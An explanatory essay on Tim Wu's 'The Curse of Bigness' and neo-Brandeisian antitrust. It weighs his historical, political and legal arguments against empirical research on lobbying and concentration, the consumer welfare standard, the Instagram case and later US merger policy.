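# Tim Wu's "The Curse of Bigness" and neo-Brandeisian antitrust for technology companies

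## What does "The Curse of Bigness" say about business size and democracy?

*The Curse of Bigness* (2018) is a short book on American antitrust law by Tim Wu, a professor at Columbia Law School. Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, prohibits monopolization, collusion between rivals and mergers that harm competition. Wu argues that when a few companies dominate an economy, they threaten self-government as well as low prices, and that Americans once knew this and wrote it into their statutes. The title comes from Louis Brandeis (1856–1941), a Boston lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, who called a chapter of his 1914 book "A Curse of Bigness". People who want antitrust to limit concentrated private power again, as Brandeis did, call themselves neo-Brandeisians. They oppose the view, dominant since about 1980, that antitrust should consider only effects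 on consumers.

### The statutes

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest of the antitrust laws. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing among rivals, and section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market. Merely having a monopoly is lawful. The Supreme Court's test distinguishes the "willful acquisition or maintenance" of monopoly power from growth through a better product, business skill or luck.

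In 1914 Congress added two more laws. The Clayton Act prohibits particular practices, as well as mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Wu writes that it "criminalized" such practices, but its main prohibitions are civil. The Federal Trade Commission Act created the FTC and gave it power over "unfair methods of competition". The Anti-Merger Act of 1950 (the Celler–Kefauver Act) made it easier for the government to block mergers, so that it could stop a giant company from forming instead of breaking it up decades later. The Justice Department and the FTC enforce these laws, and states and injured private parties can also sue.

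### Too big to be efficient, or too big for a free people

Brandeis grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, a town of small producers where his father traded grain. By the time Brandeis was in his forties, financiers such as J. P. Morgan were combining whole industries into trusts, groups of former competitors under single control. His views hardened in a fight over one of Morgan's projects, the New Haven Railroad. Morgan and his lieutenant Charles Mellen set out to merge about 336 firms into a monopoly of rail and ferry transport in the Northeast. Brandeis investigated and concluded that the company was lying to investors, bribing politicians, and paying off journalists and professors.

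At first he lost. Then Morgan's cost-cutting led to wrecks and delays on the railroad, and 24 people died in 1911 alone. In 1913 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, found accounting fraud and illicit payments. The Justice Department threatened an antitrust suit the next year, and the company, which had run out of money, split into its major pieces.

Brandeis drew from this a distinction that *The Curse of Bigness* treats as central to his thought. A company may be too large to be efficient. Whether or not it is efficient, it may also be, in his words of 1911, "too large to be tolerated among the people who desire to be free".

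Wu explains the point about efficiency with a U-shaped curve of a firm's average cost against its size. Cost falls at first, because a large factory makes each unit more cheaply than a workshop does. A car plant must be big before these savings run out, while a pizzeria needs only one industrial oven. Past some further size, cost rises again, because more employees need more managers and more elaborate controls, managers begin to look after themselves, and the firm adapts slowly. Wu's example is General Motors, which seemed a model of efficiency in the 1950s but eventually went bankrupt. Drawing on the economist Michael Jensen, Wu argues that firms grow past their best size because growth puts more resources under their managers' control. Competition may not correct this, because a large firm can also tie up distributors, hold down wages or obtain laws that keep rivals out.

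It is hard to know where on the curve a particular company sits. Wu notes that Standard Oil's stock doubled in value within a year of its breakup in 1911 and rose fivefold within several years. But share prices are poor evidence of efficiency, and demand for petrol was rising fast as Americans bought cars. The New Haven railroad is not a clear example either, since fraud and reckless spending probably did as much harm there as size.

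Brandeis thought the purpose of a democracy, and of its economy, was to let people develop their abilities and character, and that nobody who depends on another's arbitrary will for a living is free. Proof that a giant company was the cheapest producer would not have changed his mind. Wu argues that for most people an employer controls more of daily life than the government does, including working hours, physical safety and access to a bathroom. So Brandeis wanted shorter hours, pensions and good schools along with an economy of smaller firms, and he distrusted big government almost as much as big business.

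The historian Thomas McCraw attacked this outlook in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984). McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, quote his view that Brandeis focused on the small businessman at the expense of the consumer, and that "a deep-seated antipathy toward bigness clouded his judgment". Wu responds in a footnote, accusing McCraw of basic errors, such as confusing price-fixing among rivals with a manufacturer's control over the prices its retailers charge. He adds that Brandeis was also an advocate fighting a well-funded campaign built on a false story of progress, and that what McCraw calls rigidity "can also be called principle". Elsewhere Wu concedes that the small businesses Brandeis praised were often his clients.

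This answers the charge of rigidity better than the charge about consumers. Protecting small firms may make goods more expensive, which Brandeis was willing to accept for the sake of independence. Better economic arguments will not change the mind of a reader who values independence less.

### Roosevelt and the election of 1912

Brandeis supplied the philosophy, but in Wu's account Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, made the Sherman Act effective. His predecessor, William McKinley, had treated it as a symbol. Roosevelt's government sued the Northern Securities Company, in which Morgan and the railroad magnate James J. Hill had combined the competing railroads of the West. In 1904 the Supreme Court blocked the merger 5–4.

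The government next sued Standard Oil, in 1906. John D. Rockefeller had raised the company's market share from 10 percent to over 90 percent in little more than a decade, using secret railroad rebates and buying out refiners who faced ruin if they refused. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil into 34 companies.

Roosevelt objected to these firms for a different reason than Brandeis did. He admired large organizations but would not accept a company beyond the reach of elected government. He distinguished "good trusts", which had grown through ability, from "bad trusts", which abused competitors and corrupted politics. Shortly before the Standard Oil suit, he secretly offered the company's leaders a way out if they would reform and submit to government oversight. They refused. By 1912, when he ran for president again at the head of his own party, he was proposing a similar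 arrangement for the whole economy. The remaining monopolies would stand under federal supervision, a policy known as regulated monopoly. Bunk's *Unchecked Power*, an excerpt from a review of the book, points out that most neo-Brandeisians are therefore implicitly opponents of Roosevelt, whereas Wu claims him as a founder. It adds that both men accepted regulation of public utilities.

The 1912 election matters to Wu because the candidates disagreed openly about what kind of economy the country should have. Roosevelt wanted supervised monopolies, and the socialist Eugene Debs wanted publicly owned ones. William Howard Taft, the Republican president, and Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat whose economic adviser was Brandeis, both promised to restore competition. Wilson won, and he and Taft together took about 65 percent of the vote. Within two years Congress had passed the Clayton and Federal Trade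 Commission Acts. Wu reads the vote and the statutes together as a democratic choice of competition over monopoly, one that arguably has constitutional significance and that no later Congress has repealed. If he is right, judges who later narrowed antitrust law overrode a decision they had no authority to change.

The vote is weaker evidence than the legislation, especially since Congress strengthened the legislation in 1950. Taft's supporters count as voters for competition only if they chose him for his antitrust policy and not out of loyalty to the Republican Party, and Roosevelt finished ahead of him.

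### Why fewer firms might mean more influence

To explain how firms get their way in politics, Wu draws on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which changed how scholars think about interest groups. Lobbying costs money and effort, but a favourable law benefits every member of a group, even those who contributed nothing, so each member would rather someone else paid. In a large group, each member's share of the gain is tiny, so often nobody pays. Wu imagines a tax cut worth $500 to each of 100 million middle-class people. Together they would gain $50 billion, but no single person will spend the $50 million it might take to win it.

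The same arithmetic applies within an industry. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a policy is worth $300 million to an industry and costs $50 million in lobbying to win. If the industry consists of 60 equal firms, each gains $5 million, and none would pay the bill alone. If it consists of three, each gains $100 million, and any one of them would. In general a firm will pay the whole cost itself when

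V / n > C

where V is the value of the policy to the industry, n the number of equal firms and C the cost of winning it. With these numbers the line falls at six firms. Mergers that take an industry from 60 firms to ten would not, on this reasoning alone, make any firm willing to pay by itself, though ten firms can agree to share a bill more easily than 60 can.

Wu concludes that the more concentrated an industry is, "the more corrupted we can expect the political process to be". He uses "corrupted" to mean that politics favours a few groups over the public, with or without bribes. He admits that the claim is slightly overstated. He does not want judges to weigh a company's political influence case by case. In The American Conservative's interview *Against Bigness?*, he said that a case still has to rest on economic grounds, and that concern for democracy is one of the reasons for bringing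 it.

Wu's most striking figures come from the drug industry. He writes that in 2003 it spent $116 million persuading Congress to bar Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, from negotiating drug prices. He puts the estimated gain at $90 billion a year, or roughly $775 annually for every dollar spent. He attributes the entire outcome to lobbying, which is generous. Even if the figures are right, they are evidence that lobbying pays, not that an industry with fewer firms would have lobbied more. Congress partly lifted the ban in 2022.

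The arithmetic also leaves out trade associations. Sixty firms that formed one could cover the $50 million with dues of less than $1 million each, and each firm would still come out more than $4 million ahead. An association that can get its members to pay has largely solved Olson's problem without a merger. How often associations manage this is an empirical question.

### Does concentration in fact buy influence?

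Wu relies on a 2014 study by researchers at Princeton and Northwestern, who concluded that "biased pluralism" best described American politics, meaning that policy tilts toward what corporations and business and professional associations want. Other political scientists have disputed that result. Even if it is correct, it applies to organized business in general, including associations of small firms as well as monopolists, so it does little to show whether concentration is the problem.

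McCarty and Shahshahani, a political scientist and a law professor, explicitly tested Wu's claim using nearly a million reports on federal lobbying by some 42,000 organizations from 1999 to 2017. If fewer firms meant less free-riding, concentrated industries should spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, but they found no significant correlation between the two. The correlation between how concentrated an industry's sales were and how concentrated its lobbying spending was turned out to be negative, and significantly so in some of their models. Lobbying rose with a firm's revenue, but less than proportionally, and at about the same rate for the top firms in a sector as for the rest. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 largest firms by revenue were also among the 100 that spent most on lobbying.

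This is strong evidence against the simple version of Wu's claim, but weaker evidence against a more careful one. The two authors call their work primarily descriptive, and they use spending as a stand-in for influence, which they could not measure. They leave open other routes to power, such as campaign money or politicians' dependence on business investment. Comparisons between industries are also noisy because some lobby heavily for reasons unrelated to concentration, such as having the government as their main customer.

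One way to get around the noise is to follow the same companies through a merger, as Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) did for the same years in *Political Power and Market Power*. They treated the merging firms as a single unit both before and after the deal, so that adding two lobbying budgets together would not count as an increase. One method compared spending before and after mergers, and the other used economy-wide waves of mergers, to which some companies were more exposed than others. By both methods, lobbying spending rose after the average merger by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent. Trade associations also spent more. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and the rise was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the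 deal approved.

Their explanation differs a little from Olson's. When rivals win a favourable law, competition between them passes some of the benefit on to customers. A merger weakens that competition, so the firms keep more of what they gain from lobbying. The effect was stronger when the merging companies were large and when they were in the same industry, so it is unclear how much is due to concentration and how much to size.

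Car dealers provide a cleaner test. Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, collected lobbying records from 27 states. Dealers care mostly about state law, so when two dealer groups in the same state merge, the new group captures a larger share of any gain from that state's legislature. A merger across a state border mostly does not have this effect. Olson's theory therefore predicts that lobbying will rise after in-state mergers but change little after border mergers. As predicted, after a large in-state merger, lobbying rose by 55 to 70 percent, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state, while border mergers had no such effect. Bills that the dealers favoured also became 7.2 percentage points more likely to pass, so the lobbying seems to have worked in this case.

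But the same industry shows that political strength does not require having few firms. The United States had about 16,800 franchised dealerships in 2022, and most dealers owned only one or two, yet their state associations lobby almost every year. State laws typically forbid carmakers to sell directly to the public and restrict new dealerships that would compete with existing ones. Moshary and Slattery cite earlier research concluding that these laws transfer money to dealers from both manufacturers and consumers, and that dealers may owe their favourable treatment to their large footprint in local economies. Carmakers, by contrast, have plants in relatively few states. Being spread thinly across the country may be an advantage when legislators represent districts, although it is a handicap in Olson's logic.

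Small firms have shaped antitrust law. A wholesale grocers' association championed the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which limits the discounts that suppliers can give to big buyers such as chain stores. According to McCarty and Shahshahani, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp uses that episode to warn that a more political antitrust would invite more capture by special interests. In McCarty and Shahshahani's data, associations made up 12 percent of lobbying organizations and 22 percent of the spending. Mergers seem to make an industry lobby harder, but breaking up its largest members would leave the trade association in place.

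More lobbying may help voters in one way. In the theoretical model in Broso and Valletti's *Mergers, Lobbying, and Elections* (2026), mergers increase both lobbying and the danger of higher prices. Policy becomes more visibly distorted, so voters can more easily recognize the politicians who serve the firms. The model does not establish whether real voters notice.

Wu's most serious claim is that Germany's tolerance of monopolies in key industries made it easier for Hitler to rise and rule. He names Krupp in armaments, Siemens in infrastructure and the chemical combine I.G. Farben, some 24 of whose executives stood trial at Nuremberg. *The Curse of Bigness* relies largely on American official reports from the 1940s, including one stating that the monopolies "brought Hitler to power". Historians have long debated that, and there is much stronger evidence for what these companies did under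 the Nazis than for their role in bringing them to power. Wu himself describes industrialists backing a Nazi "regime" over the 1930s, which suggests support for a government already in office. Germany had also been through a lost war, ruinous inflation and mass unemployment, and a single country's history cannot show how much monopoly contributed beyond these.

Wu was more guarded when he spoke to The American Conservative. He said that dictatorships and monopolized economies tend to go together, and that "we have to ask whether these things are related". Many American politicians of the 1940s were sure that they were. Senator Estes Kefauver told his colleagues that economic concentration ended in either a fascist state or a socialist one, and in 1950 Congress passed the Anti-Merger Act that bears his name.

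## Why does Wu reject the consumer welfare standard, and would his replacement work?

For most of the twentieth century, American courts held that the antitrust laws protected competition, and sometimes small businesses too. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has held that they protect consumer welfare. Wu thinks this change had no basis in anything Congress did and made the laws much weaker. He wants judges to go back to asking whether a company's conduct suppresses competition. His critics reply that judges already ask this, so the dispute is partly about whether the problem is the standard or the way courts have applied it.

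### From Aaron Director to the Supreme Court

The consumer welfare standard came from the University of Chicago. By the 1950s, Aaron Director was co-teaching the law school's antitrust course and using simple price theory to criticize the Supreme Court's decisions. He asked whether each rule left buyers better off, usually through lower prices, and often concluded that it did not. A rule meant to preserve competition could protect an inefficient company from a rival that would have charged less. His students and associates, including the future judges Robert Bork, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, became known as the Chicago School. According to *The Curse of Bigness*, they presumed from the start that an industry's existing structure was the efficient one.

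Director was arguing about what the law should do, but Bork, a former socialist whom Director's class had won over to free markets, claimed that the law had meant this all along. In a 1966 article on the debates over the Sherman Act, he concluded that Congress had wanted courts to maximize consumer welfare and nothing else, and he developed the argument in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). A year later, in a case about whether buyers of hearing aids could sue over inflated prices, the Supreme Court quoted his book and declared that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

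Wu thinks Bork won judges over by giving them one simple question for hard cases and presenting it as judicial restraint. The appeals court judge Douglas Ginsburg is more admiring in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, where he calls the standard's acceptance a victory for economic rationality and the rule of law. He notes that it led the Supreme Court to overrule about half a dozen of its own precedents. Several of these had banned certain agreements between manufacturers and retailers outright, such as those assigning each dealer a territory. Courts now judge such agreements case by case, by their likely effects. Wu concedes that the old bans were hard to justify.

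As Hovenkamp points out in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?*, Bork included producers' profits in "consumer welfare", which is not how most people now use the phrase. Bork called the total "merely another term for the wealth of the nation". To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the only two makers of a product sell 100 units at $10, which is also their cost per unit. They merge, raise the price to $12 and sell 80 units, while the merger cuts their cost per unit to $9.50.

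- The remaining customers pay 80 × $2 = $160 more, all of which goes to the company.
- The customers who stop buying lose about ½ × 20 × $2 = $20 of benefit, which nobody gains.
- The company saves 80 × $0.50 = $40 in costs.

Bork would allow the merger because the $40 saved is more than the $20 lost. Under the standard as most people now understand it, the merger is unlawful because customers are $180 worse off.

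Hovenkamp adds that few cases have depended on this choice. Bork's attitude to evidence mattered much more. He believed most practices challenged under antitrust law saved money, and he wanted courts to assume these savings without making companies prove them.

Today's standard also has a narrow version, which counts only prices, and a broad one, under which a company can also harm consumers by reducing output, letting quality decline or slowing innovation. Hovenkamp defends the broad version, which courts officially apply. According to Melamed and Petit's *Before "After Consumer Welfare"* (2018), a plaintiff normally has to prove that the company did something other than compete on the merits, and that this left it with more market power than it would otherwise have had. Courts condemn price-fixing, however, without examining its effects.

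### Wu's objections

Wu's historical objection is the easiest to accept. He writes that members of Congress never mentioned "consumer welfare" or "allocative efficiency" in their debates, but repeatedly returned to the choice between competition and monopoly. Senator John Sherman cared about what buyers paid, but he also wanted the law to fight "inequality of condition, of wealth, and opportunity". Hovenkamp, who supports the consumer welfare standard, wrote in 1989 that nothing in the legislative history came close to Bork's conclusion. According to Wu, even Ginsburg doubts that Congress intended that standard.

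But the same history does not specifically support Wu's test. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that one of Congress's purposes was to preserve an economy of small units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost". In *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?*, Wu (2018) acknowledges that a law with several goals might be more faithful to Congress. He chooses one goal because courts now expect one, a preference Bork had also appealed to.

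Wu also objects to how the standard works in court. He says that nobody can measure welfare directly, so lawyers and economists argue about prices, which they can measure. It is harder to prove that a merger will slow innovation or that a monopolist has kept a new rival from getting started. Agencies therefore concentrate on price-fixing and mergers with obvious price effects, and leave too much else unchallenged.

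His example is the 2018 merger of AT&T and Time Warner. AT&T owned the satellite television service DirecTV, and Time Warner owned channels, such as CNN and TNT, that DirecTV's competitors also carried. The Justice Department argued that the merged company could charge those competitors more, because some of their customers would switch to DirecTV if they lost the channels. Wu thinks this was clearly the kind of merger Congress meant to stop in 1950. He complains that the case, which the government lost, instead depended on whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month.

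An increase of 45 cents a month comes to $54 million a year for every ten million households. The judge found that the government's economic model had not reliably shown that prices would rise at all; he did not rule that 45 cents was too little to matter. His finding supports Wu's complaint that courts demand a great deal of proof, but it does not show that the aim of consumer welfare is to blame. If the legal question had been whether the merger suppressed competition, the government would still have needed to show that AT&T could make its rivals pay more, which was the main point in dispute. It would only have been spared from showing that the rivals' higher costs would raise their customers' bills.

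Melamed and Petit make this argument more generally. Courts have worried more about condemning harmless conduct than about excusing harmful conduct, largely because they believe that markets correct themselves. A judge can drop that belief and keep the consumer welfare standard. Courts could lighten the burden of proof, or rely more on presumptions like the one the Supreme Court adopted in 1963 against mergers that greatly increase concentration. Melamed and Petit also cite cases in which price was not the issue. In 1985 the Court ruled against an Aspen ski company that had stopped offering a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival. One reason for the ruling was that skiers valued the ticket. In 2001 an appeals court condemned Microsoft for practices that made it harder for new competitors to enter.

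Wu grants that the standard can cover such harms in theory. He objects to what has happened in practice, and a few good decisions over several decades do not refute that objection. But it is hard to say how much the standard itself contributed, because Bork introduced the new aim and the heavy burden of proof together.

### Brandeis's test

Wu takes his replacement from *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), in which Brandeis wrote the Supreme Court's opinion. Brandeis's test was whether a restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or "may suppress or even destroy competition". Wu would have courts apply this test in nearly every antitrust case, so they would no longer have to decide whether consumers had gained or lost in the end.

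Wu rejects the consumer welfare standard because he thinks courts are better at protecting a process than at maximizing a value. He compares judges to referees in American football, who can recognize a foul but could hardly run a game to maximize "fan welfare".

Melamed and Petit answer that judges don't try to maximize anything; courts already call fouls, and they use consumer welfare to help decide what should count as one. The sports analogy rather supports this view. Professional basketball introduced the shot clock in 1954 because slow games bored the fans. Referees can enforce it without thinking about the fans, but the rule exists for the fans' benefit. Someone has to write the rules of competition too, and a judge cannot determine from "protect competition" alone whether a dominant shop's deep discounts are a foul.

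Brandeis's own case shows how much the test leaves open. The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, had a rule for members buying grain still on its way to the city. Between the end of one day's trading and the start of the next, they had to pay the closing price. The government called this price-fixing, but Brandeis upheld the rule after considering its history, purpose and effects on the market.

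In his article, Wu also changes Brandeis's question slightly, from what a restraint *may* do to whether conduct is "meant to" suppress competition. A company can damage competition without intending to, or intend to and fail. Wu keeps Brandeis's wording in *The Curse of Bigness*, which is probably the better choice because a case then doesn't depend on what executives happened to write down.

According to Melamed and Petit, Wu would also stop requiring proof that the conduct increased a company's market power. That requirement screens out trivial cases, such as whether McDonald's breaks the law by selling a burger, fries and a drink together as a Happy Meal. Their description is not quite fair to Wu, who wants enforcers to check that a company has enough market power to affect competition and to look for "some evidence" that it has distorted the competitive process. But he does not say how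 much evidence is enough, and judges would have to settle that before they could use the test to decide a close case.

### Instagram under both tests

Facebook announced in April 2012 that it would buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in cash and shares. By August, according to ITPro's *Facebook-Instagram merger gets US FTC approval*, a fall in Facebook's share price had reduced the deal's value to about $747 million. Instagram had gained some 30 million users in eighteen months. It charged them nothing and had no advertising revenue.

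The FTC (2012) voted 5–0 to close its investigation of Facebook's purchase of Instagram without taking action. The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition regulator, closed its own case the same month (OFT, *Facebook / Instagram Inc*, 2012). In *The Curse of Bigness*, Wu summarizes the British reasoning with some scorn. The regulator concluded that the companies did not compete for users, because Facebook had no important photo app, or for advertisers, because Instagram had no advertising revenue. Wu replies that any teenager could have told the regulators that the two companies competed, because teenagers were the ones switching platforms.

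A court that considered only prices would have had almost nothing to examine, because Instagram was free to users, would remain free after the deal, and had no advertising rates to raise.

Under the broad version of consumer welfare, the government could have made a case, but with difficulty. It would have needed to show that Instagram was likely to become a serious rival to Facebook, and that this rivalry would benefit someone, perhaps by giving users better privacy or advertisers lower rates. If Facebook replied that its money and engineers would improve Instagram, the court would have had to compare Instagram's likely future under Facebook with its likely future as a rival. All of this would have been guesswork about a very young company, in a business where the once-dominant MySpace had collapsed within a few years.

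Wu's test would have made the case shorter. Facebook was dominant in social networking but weak on mobile phones, where Instagram was strong. It dealt with this challenger by buying it instead of building something better, and *Time* magazine described the deal as "neutralizing a nascent competitor". For Wu, those facts are enough to decide the case without estimating what users would have gained from a separate Instagram.

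The government would still have needed to show that Instagram was a likely rival, which was perhaps the hardest part. Facebook had about 900 million users in 2012, and large companies often buy small ones whose products complement their own. If Instagram was mainly a camera app for people who then posted their pictures on Facebook, the purchase suppressed very little competition. An honest judge could have decided that question either way in 2012, under either test. The FTC later sued to undo the purchase and lost at trial in 2025.

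Regulators can get better at this kind of prediction while keeping consumer benefit as their goal. The OFT's successor has a legal duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Corbetta and Perkins report in *Frameworks for Dynamic Competition* that it revised its merger guidelines in 2021, and that concerns about future competition were an important factor when it prohibited Meta (formerly Facebook) from acquiring Giphy, a library of animated images.

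### Discretion, lobbying and low prices

Ginsburg worries mainly about discretion. Before the Chicago School, he argues, judges were "freely choosing among multiple, incommensurable, and often conflicting values". In his later speech he reviews recent proposals to use antitrust to save jobs, raise wages, reduce inequality or protect the environment, and finds none practical. He asks what an antitrust agency could do about inequality besides hindering business success.

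Most of this does not apply to Wu, whose test has a single aim. It applies better to the "effective competition" standard proposed by economist Marshall Steinbaum and law professor Maurice Stucke. Like Wu, they would protect competition instead of measuring welfare, and they explicitly include competition for workers and suppliers. But they also want antitrust to preserve opportunities for competitors, promote individual well-being and disperse private power. If a merger would lower consumer prices but leave small suppliers with fewer buyers, a judge would have to decide which of these aims came first.

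Vague aims may also encourage lobbying. Elyse Dorsey, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright make this argument in Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018), a Facebook-sponsored collection that also included Wu's article. When an agency can justify almost any decision, they argue, a company that is losing customers has more to gain from complaining about its rival. An investigation can tie the rival up for years even if it comes to nothing.

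This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They cite a study in which economic factors explained at most about 60 percent of the variation between industries in how many cases the Justice Department brought from 1945 to 1970. Lobbying might account for some of the rest, but so might anything else the study left out. Another study found that pressure from Congress led the FTC to challenge more mergers in the 1980s. By then the Supreme Court had adopted the consumer welfare standard, so a clear aim evidently did not keep politics out.

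Hovenkamp writes that neo-Brandeisians often treat low prices as the enemy when a large company offers them and smaller, higher-cost rivals suffer. He argues that they have yet to show that most people would prefer smaller firms and higher prices, and that what people buy suggests they would not. Some older cases support his criticism. In *Utah Pie* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a Salt Lake City frozen-pie maker that had sued three national companies over their low prices, even though the local firm was profitable and had the largest share of the market.

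Wu answers that if competition is fair, companies with better and cheaper products will win. He thinks people who accuse him of protecting inefficient firms lack faith in competition. Utah Pie would probably have lost under his test, since he tells enforcers to consider whether the complaint comes from an incumbent and whether the conduct is simply offering a better or cheaper product. This is a good reply to Hovenkamp, but it moves Wu away from Brandeis, who would have accepted higher prices to keep an economy of independent businesses. Under Wu's test, an efficient giant that competed fairly could drive those businesses out.

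### What a judge could do with politics

Wu is inconsistent about the role of politics in antitrust. In his chapter on Roosevelt, he writes that economic considerations "should govern any individual case", while fear of concentrated political power should shape "the broad tenor of antitrust enforcement". But in the final chapter of *The Curse of Bigness*, he writes that his kind of analysis "also implicates political considerations".

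The article from which Wu adapted that passage helps explain the contradiction. In the article, the remark followed five questions for enforcers, which Wu left out of the book. The last was whether the conduct affected "important non-economic values, particularly political values", for example by preserving an oligopoly with political influence.

It is hard to see how a judge could use the fifth question. Suppose a merger would not suppress competition but would create a company with great influence in Congress. A judge who blocked it would be deciding an individual case on political grounds, which Wu says should not happen. If the merger would suppress competition, it is unlawful anyway. A judge could perhaps use politics to decide a case when the economic evidence is evenly balanced, but Wu does not propose this. Melamed and Petit object that he does not identify the political values he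 has in mind or explain how to weigh them.

The question is more useful to an agency deciding which cases to bring, since no agency can pursue every case it might win. An agency could reasonably start with the industries whose political power worries it most, and then prove each case on economic grounds. This fits what Wu says about the tenor of enforcement, although in the article he also hopes his questions will eventually influence the courts.

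The risk is that a government will choose its targets for worse reasons than Wu's. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump promised to block the AT&T and Time Warner merger because it would put too much power in too few hands, which is close to Wu's reasoning. He was also attacking CNN, which Time Warner owned. After his Justice Department sued to block the merger, AT&T asked for records of the department's communications with the White House about it. The judge refused, and the trial focused on the merger's economic effects.

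## What did Wu propose for the tech giants, and what happened when governments tried it?

Wu wrote in 2018 that no industry was riper than technology for a return to big antitrust cases. By 2024 the federal government had sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. It has since won two cases against Google and lost one against Meta, and no court has broken up any of the four.

### Buying and copying rivals

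In the chapter *The Rise of the Tech Trusts*, Wu recalls how quickly internet companies used to come and go. AOL, Netscape and MySpace each looked unbeatable and then collapsed, which persuaded many people that no online monopoly could last. But Google, Facebook and Amazon stayed on top, mainly, Wu argues, because they bought the companies that might have replaced them. By his count, Facebook made 67 acquisitions without a challenge, Amazon 91 and Google 214, though regulators put conditions on a few of Google's. He told Columbia Magazine that regulators went easy on the industry because people thought technology companies could do no wrong and feared that interference would stop them innovating.

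Wu acknowledges that in many cases the buyer mainly wanted a start-up's employees, so his argument depends on perhaps ten deals rather than on the totals. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and paid $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Google already had a video service when it bought YouTube, and a dominant map service when it bought Waze. It also bought AdMob, a competitor in advertising. The government allowed that deal on the theory that Apple might become a serious competitor, which Wu says never happened. Amazon bought online shops such as Zappos and Diapers.com.

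Wu compares these acquisitions to Rockefeller's buying campaign, although he grants that most of the sellers were glad to get the money. The Waze deal is one of his weaker examples. He calls it "a fairly blatant merger to monopoly", but Apple had launched its own map app the year before.

When buying a rival was not practical, the companies copied it. Google put reviews from Yelp, a guide to local businesses, on its own pages until the FTC told it to stop. Facebook imitated one Snapchat feature after another. Wu accepts copying as a normal part of competition, but he objects when a dominant company spies on a rival, summons it to a meeting to copy it more accurately, or discourages investors from funding it.

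### The agenda

Wu's priority in *The Curse of Bigness* is merger review. He wants Congress to make clear that the government can block a merger without firm proof that prices will rise. Deals worth more than $6 billion would have to meet a stricter standard, and he suggests banning outright any merger that leaves fewer than four major firms in a market. He also worries about investment funds that own large stakes in several competitors, as they do in the airline industry.

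Wu would also make merger review more public. American agencies review mergers in secret, under rules that resemble those of a criminal investigation. He would require companies to file their comments publicly, let anyone else comment, and require the agency to publish any proposed settlement before agreeing to it.

In *Antitrust's "Curse of Bigness" Problem*, the law professor Daniel Sokol (2020) argues that such a system would be as open to capture by special interests as any other regulator, and that Wu never specifies workable rules or burdens of proof. That is a fair criticism of much of the agenda, but the four-firm rule is about as workable as a merger rule can be, once a court has defined the market and decided which firms are "major". Its weakness is that it is blunt, since it would stop the third- and fourth-largest companies from combining to challenge the two ahead of them.

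Wu also wants more lawsuits against established monopolies, and more breakups. Breakups are structural remedies, which change what a company owns, while conduct remedies set rules for its behavior. Wu prefers breakups partly because they are "effectively, self-executing". He argues that agencies are good at investigating but lack the staff and skills to monitor a company for years afterwards. He admires Europe for continuing to bring big cases, but told BRINK News, in *Is Antitrust Enforcement the West's Best Weapon Against Chinese Tech?*, that its complicated conduct remedies did not seem to work.

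Wu's leading candidate for a breakup was Facebook. He thought that separating it from Instagram and WhatsApp would do society little harm, since he saw no important efficiencies in combining them. Independent networks might compete to offer better privacy, and no single company would have so much power over speech.

History only partly supports the claim that breakups need no ongoing supervision. After the telephone monopoly AT&T was split up in 1984, a federal judge spent more than a decade ruling on which businesses its former parts could enter. A breakup probably needs the least supervision when the pieces were recently separate companies, as Instagram and WhatsApp were.

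Wu's most radical proposal comes from Britain, where the competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. In 2009 it ordered BAA, the owner of Heathrow, to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports. Wu would give American agencies a similar power over companies that have been dominant for at least ten years, but Congress has not done so.

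### From Utah to the White House

At a conference in Utah in October 2019, the law professor Daniel Crane challenged critics of antitrust to say what they would do instead. Wu, Marshall Steinbaum and Lina Khan, then at Columbia, replied with a short manifesto. According to the University of Utah's *What is the “Utah Statement?*, it declared that "deconcentrating and democratizing power is the aim of antitrust". It said agencies should block a harmful merger instead of negotiating terms that let it proceed, and break up a company that uses monopoly power to reduce competition. This goes beyond the test Wu had proposed a year earlier, under which judges would protect competition but not spread power for its own sake.

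Two of the three soon had a chance to act on it. In 2021 Wu became President Biden's special assistant for technology and competition policy, and Khan became chair of the FTC. Wu helped draft the executive order on competition that Biden signed that July. It contained 72 initiatives, on subjects from hearing aids to employment contracts, and Biden used it to ask the agencies to look harder at dominant platforms' purchases of young competitors. The order could not change the antitrust statutes, and Donald Trump revoked it in August 2025.

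The order also encouraged the FTC and the Justice Department to rewrite their merger guidelines, which explain how they decide whether to challenge a deal. They published new ones in December 2023. Like earlier versions, these measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. Suppose four firms each have 25 percent of a market, and two of them merge:

- before the merger, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500;
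- afterwards it is 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

The guidelines presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. This merger raises it by 1,250, so the companies would have to show that competition will not suffer. The 2010 guidelines would also have presumed harm here, since their thresholds were a rise of 200 and a level of 2,500. The lower thresholds matter more in less concentrated markets. If two of six equal firms merge, the index rises from about 1,667 to 2,222, which is above the new threshold of 1,800 but below the old one.

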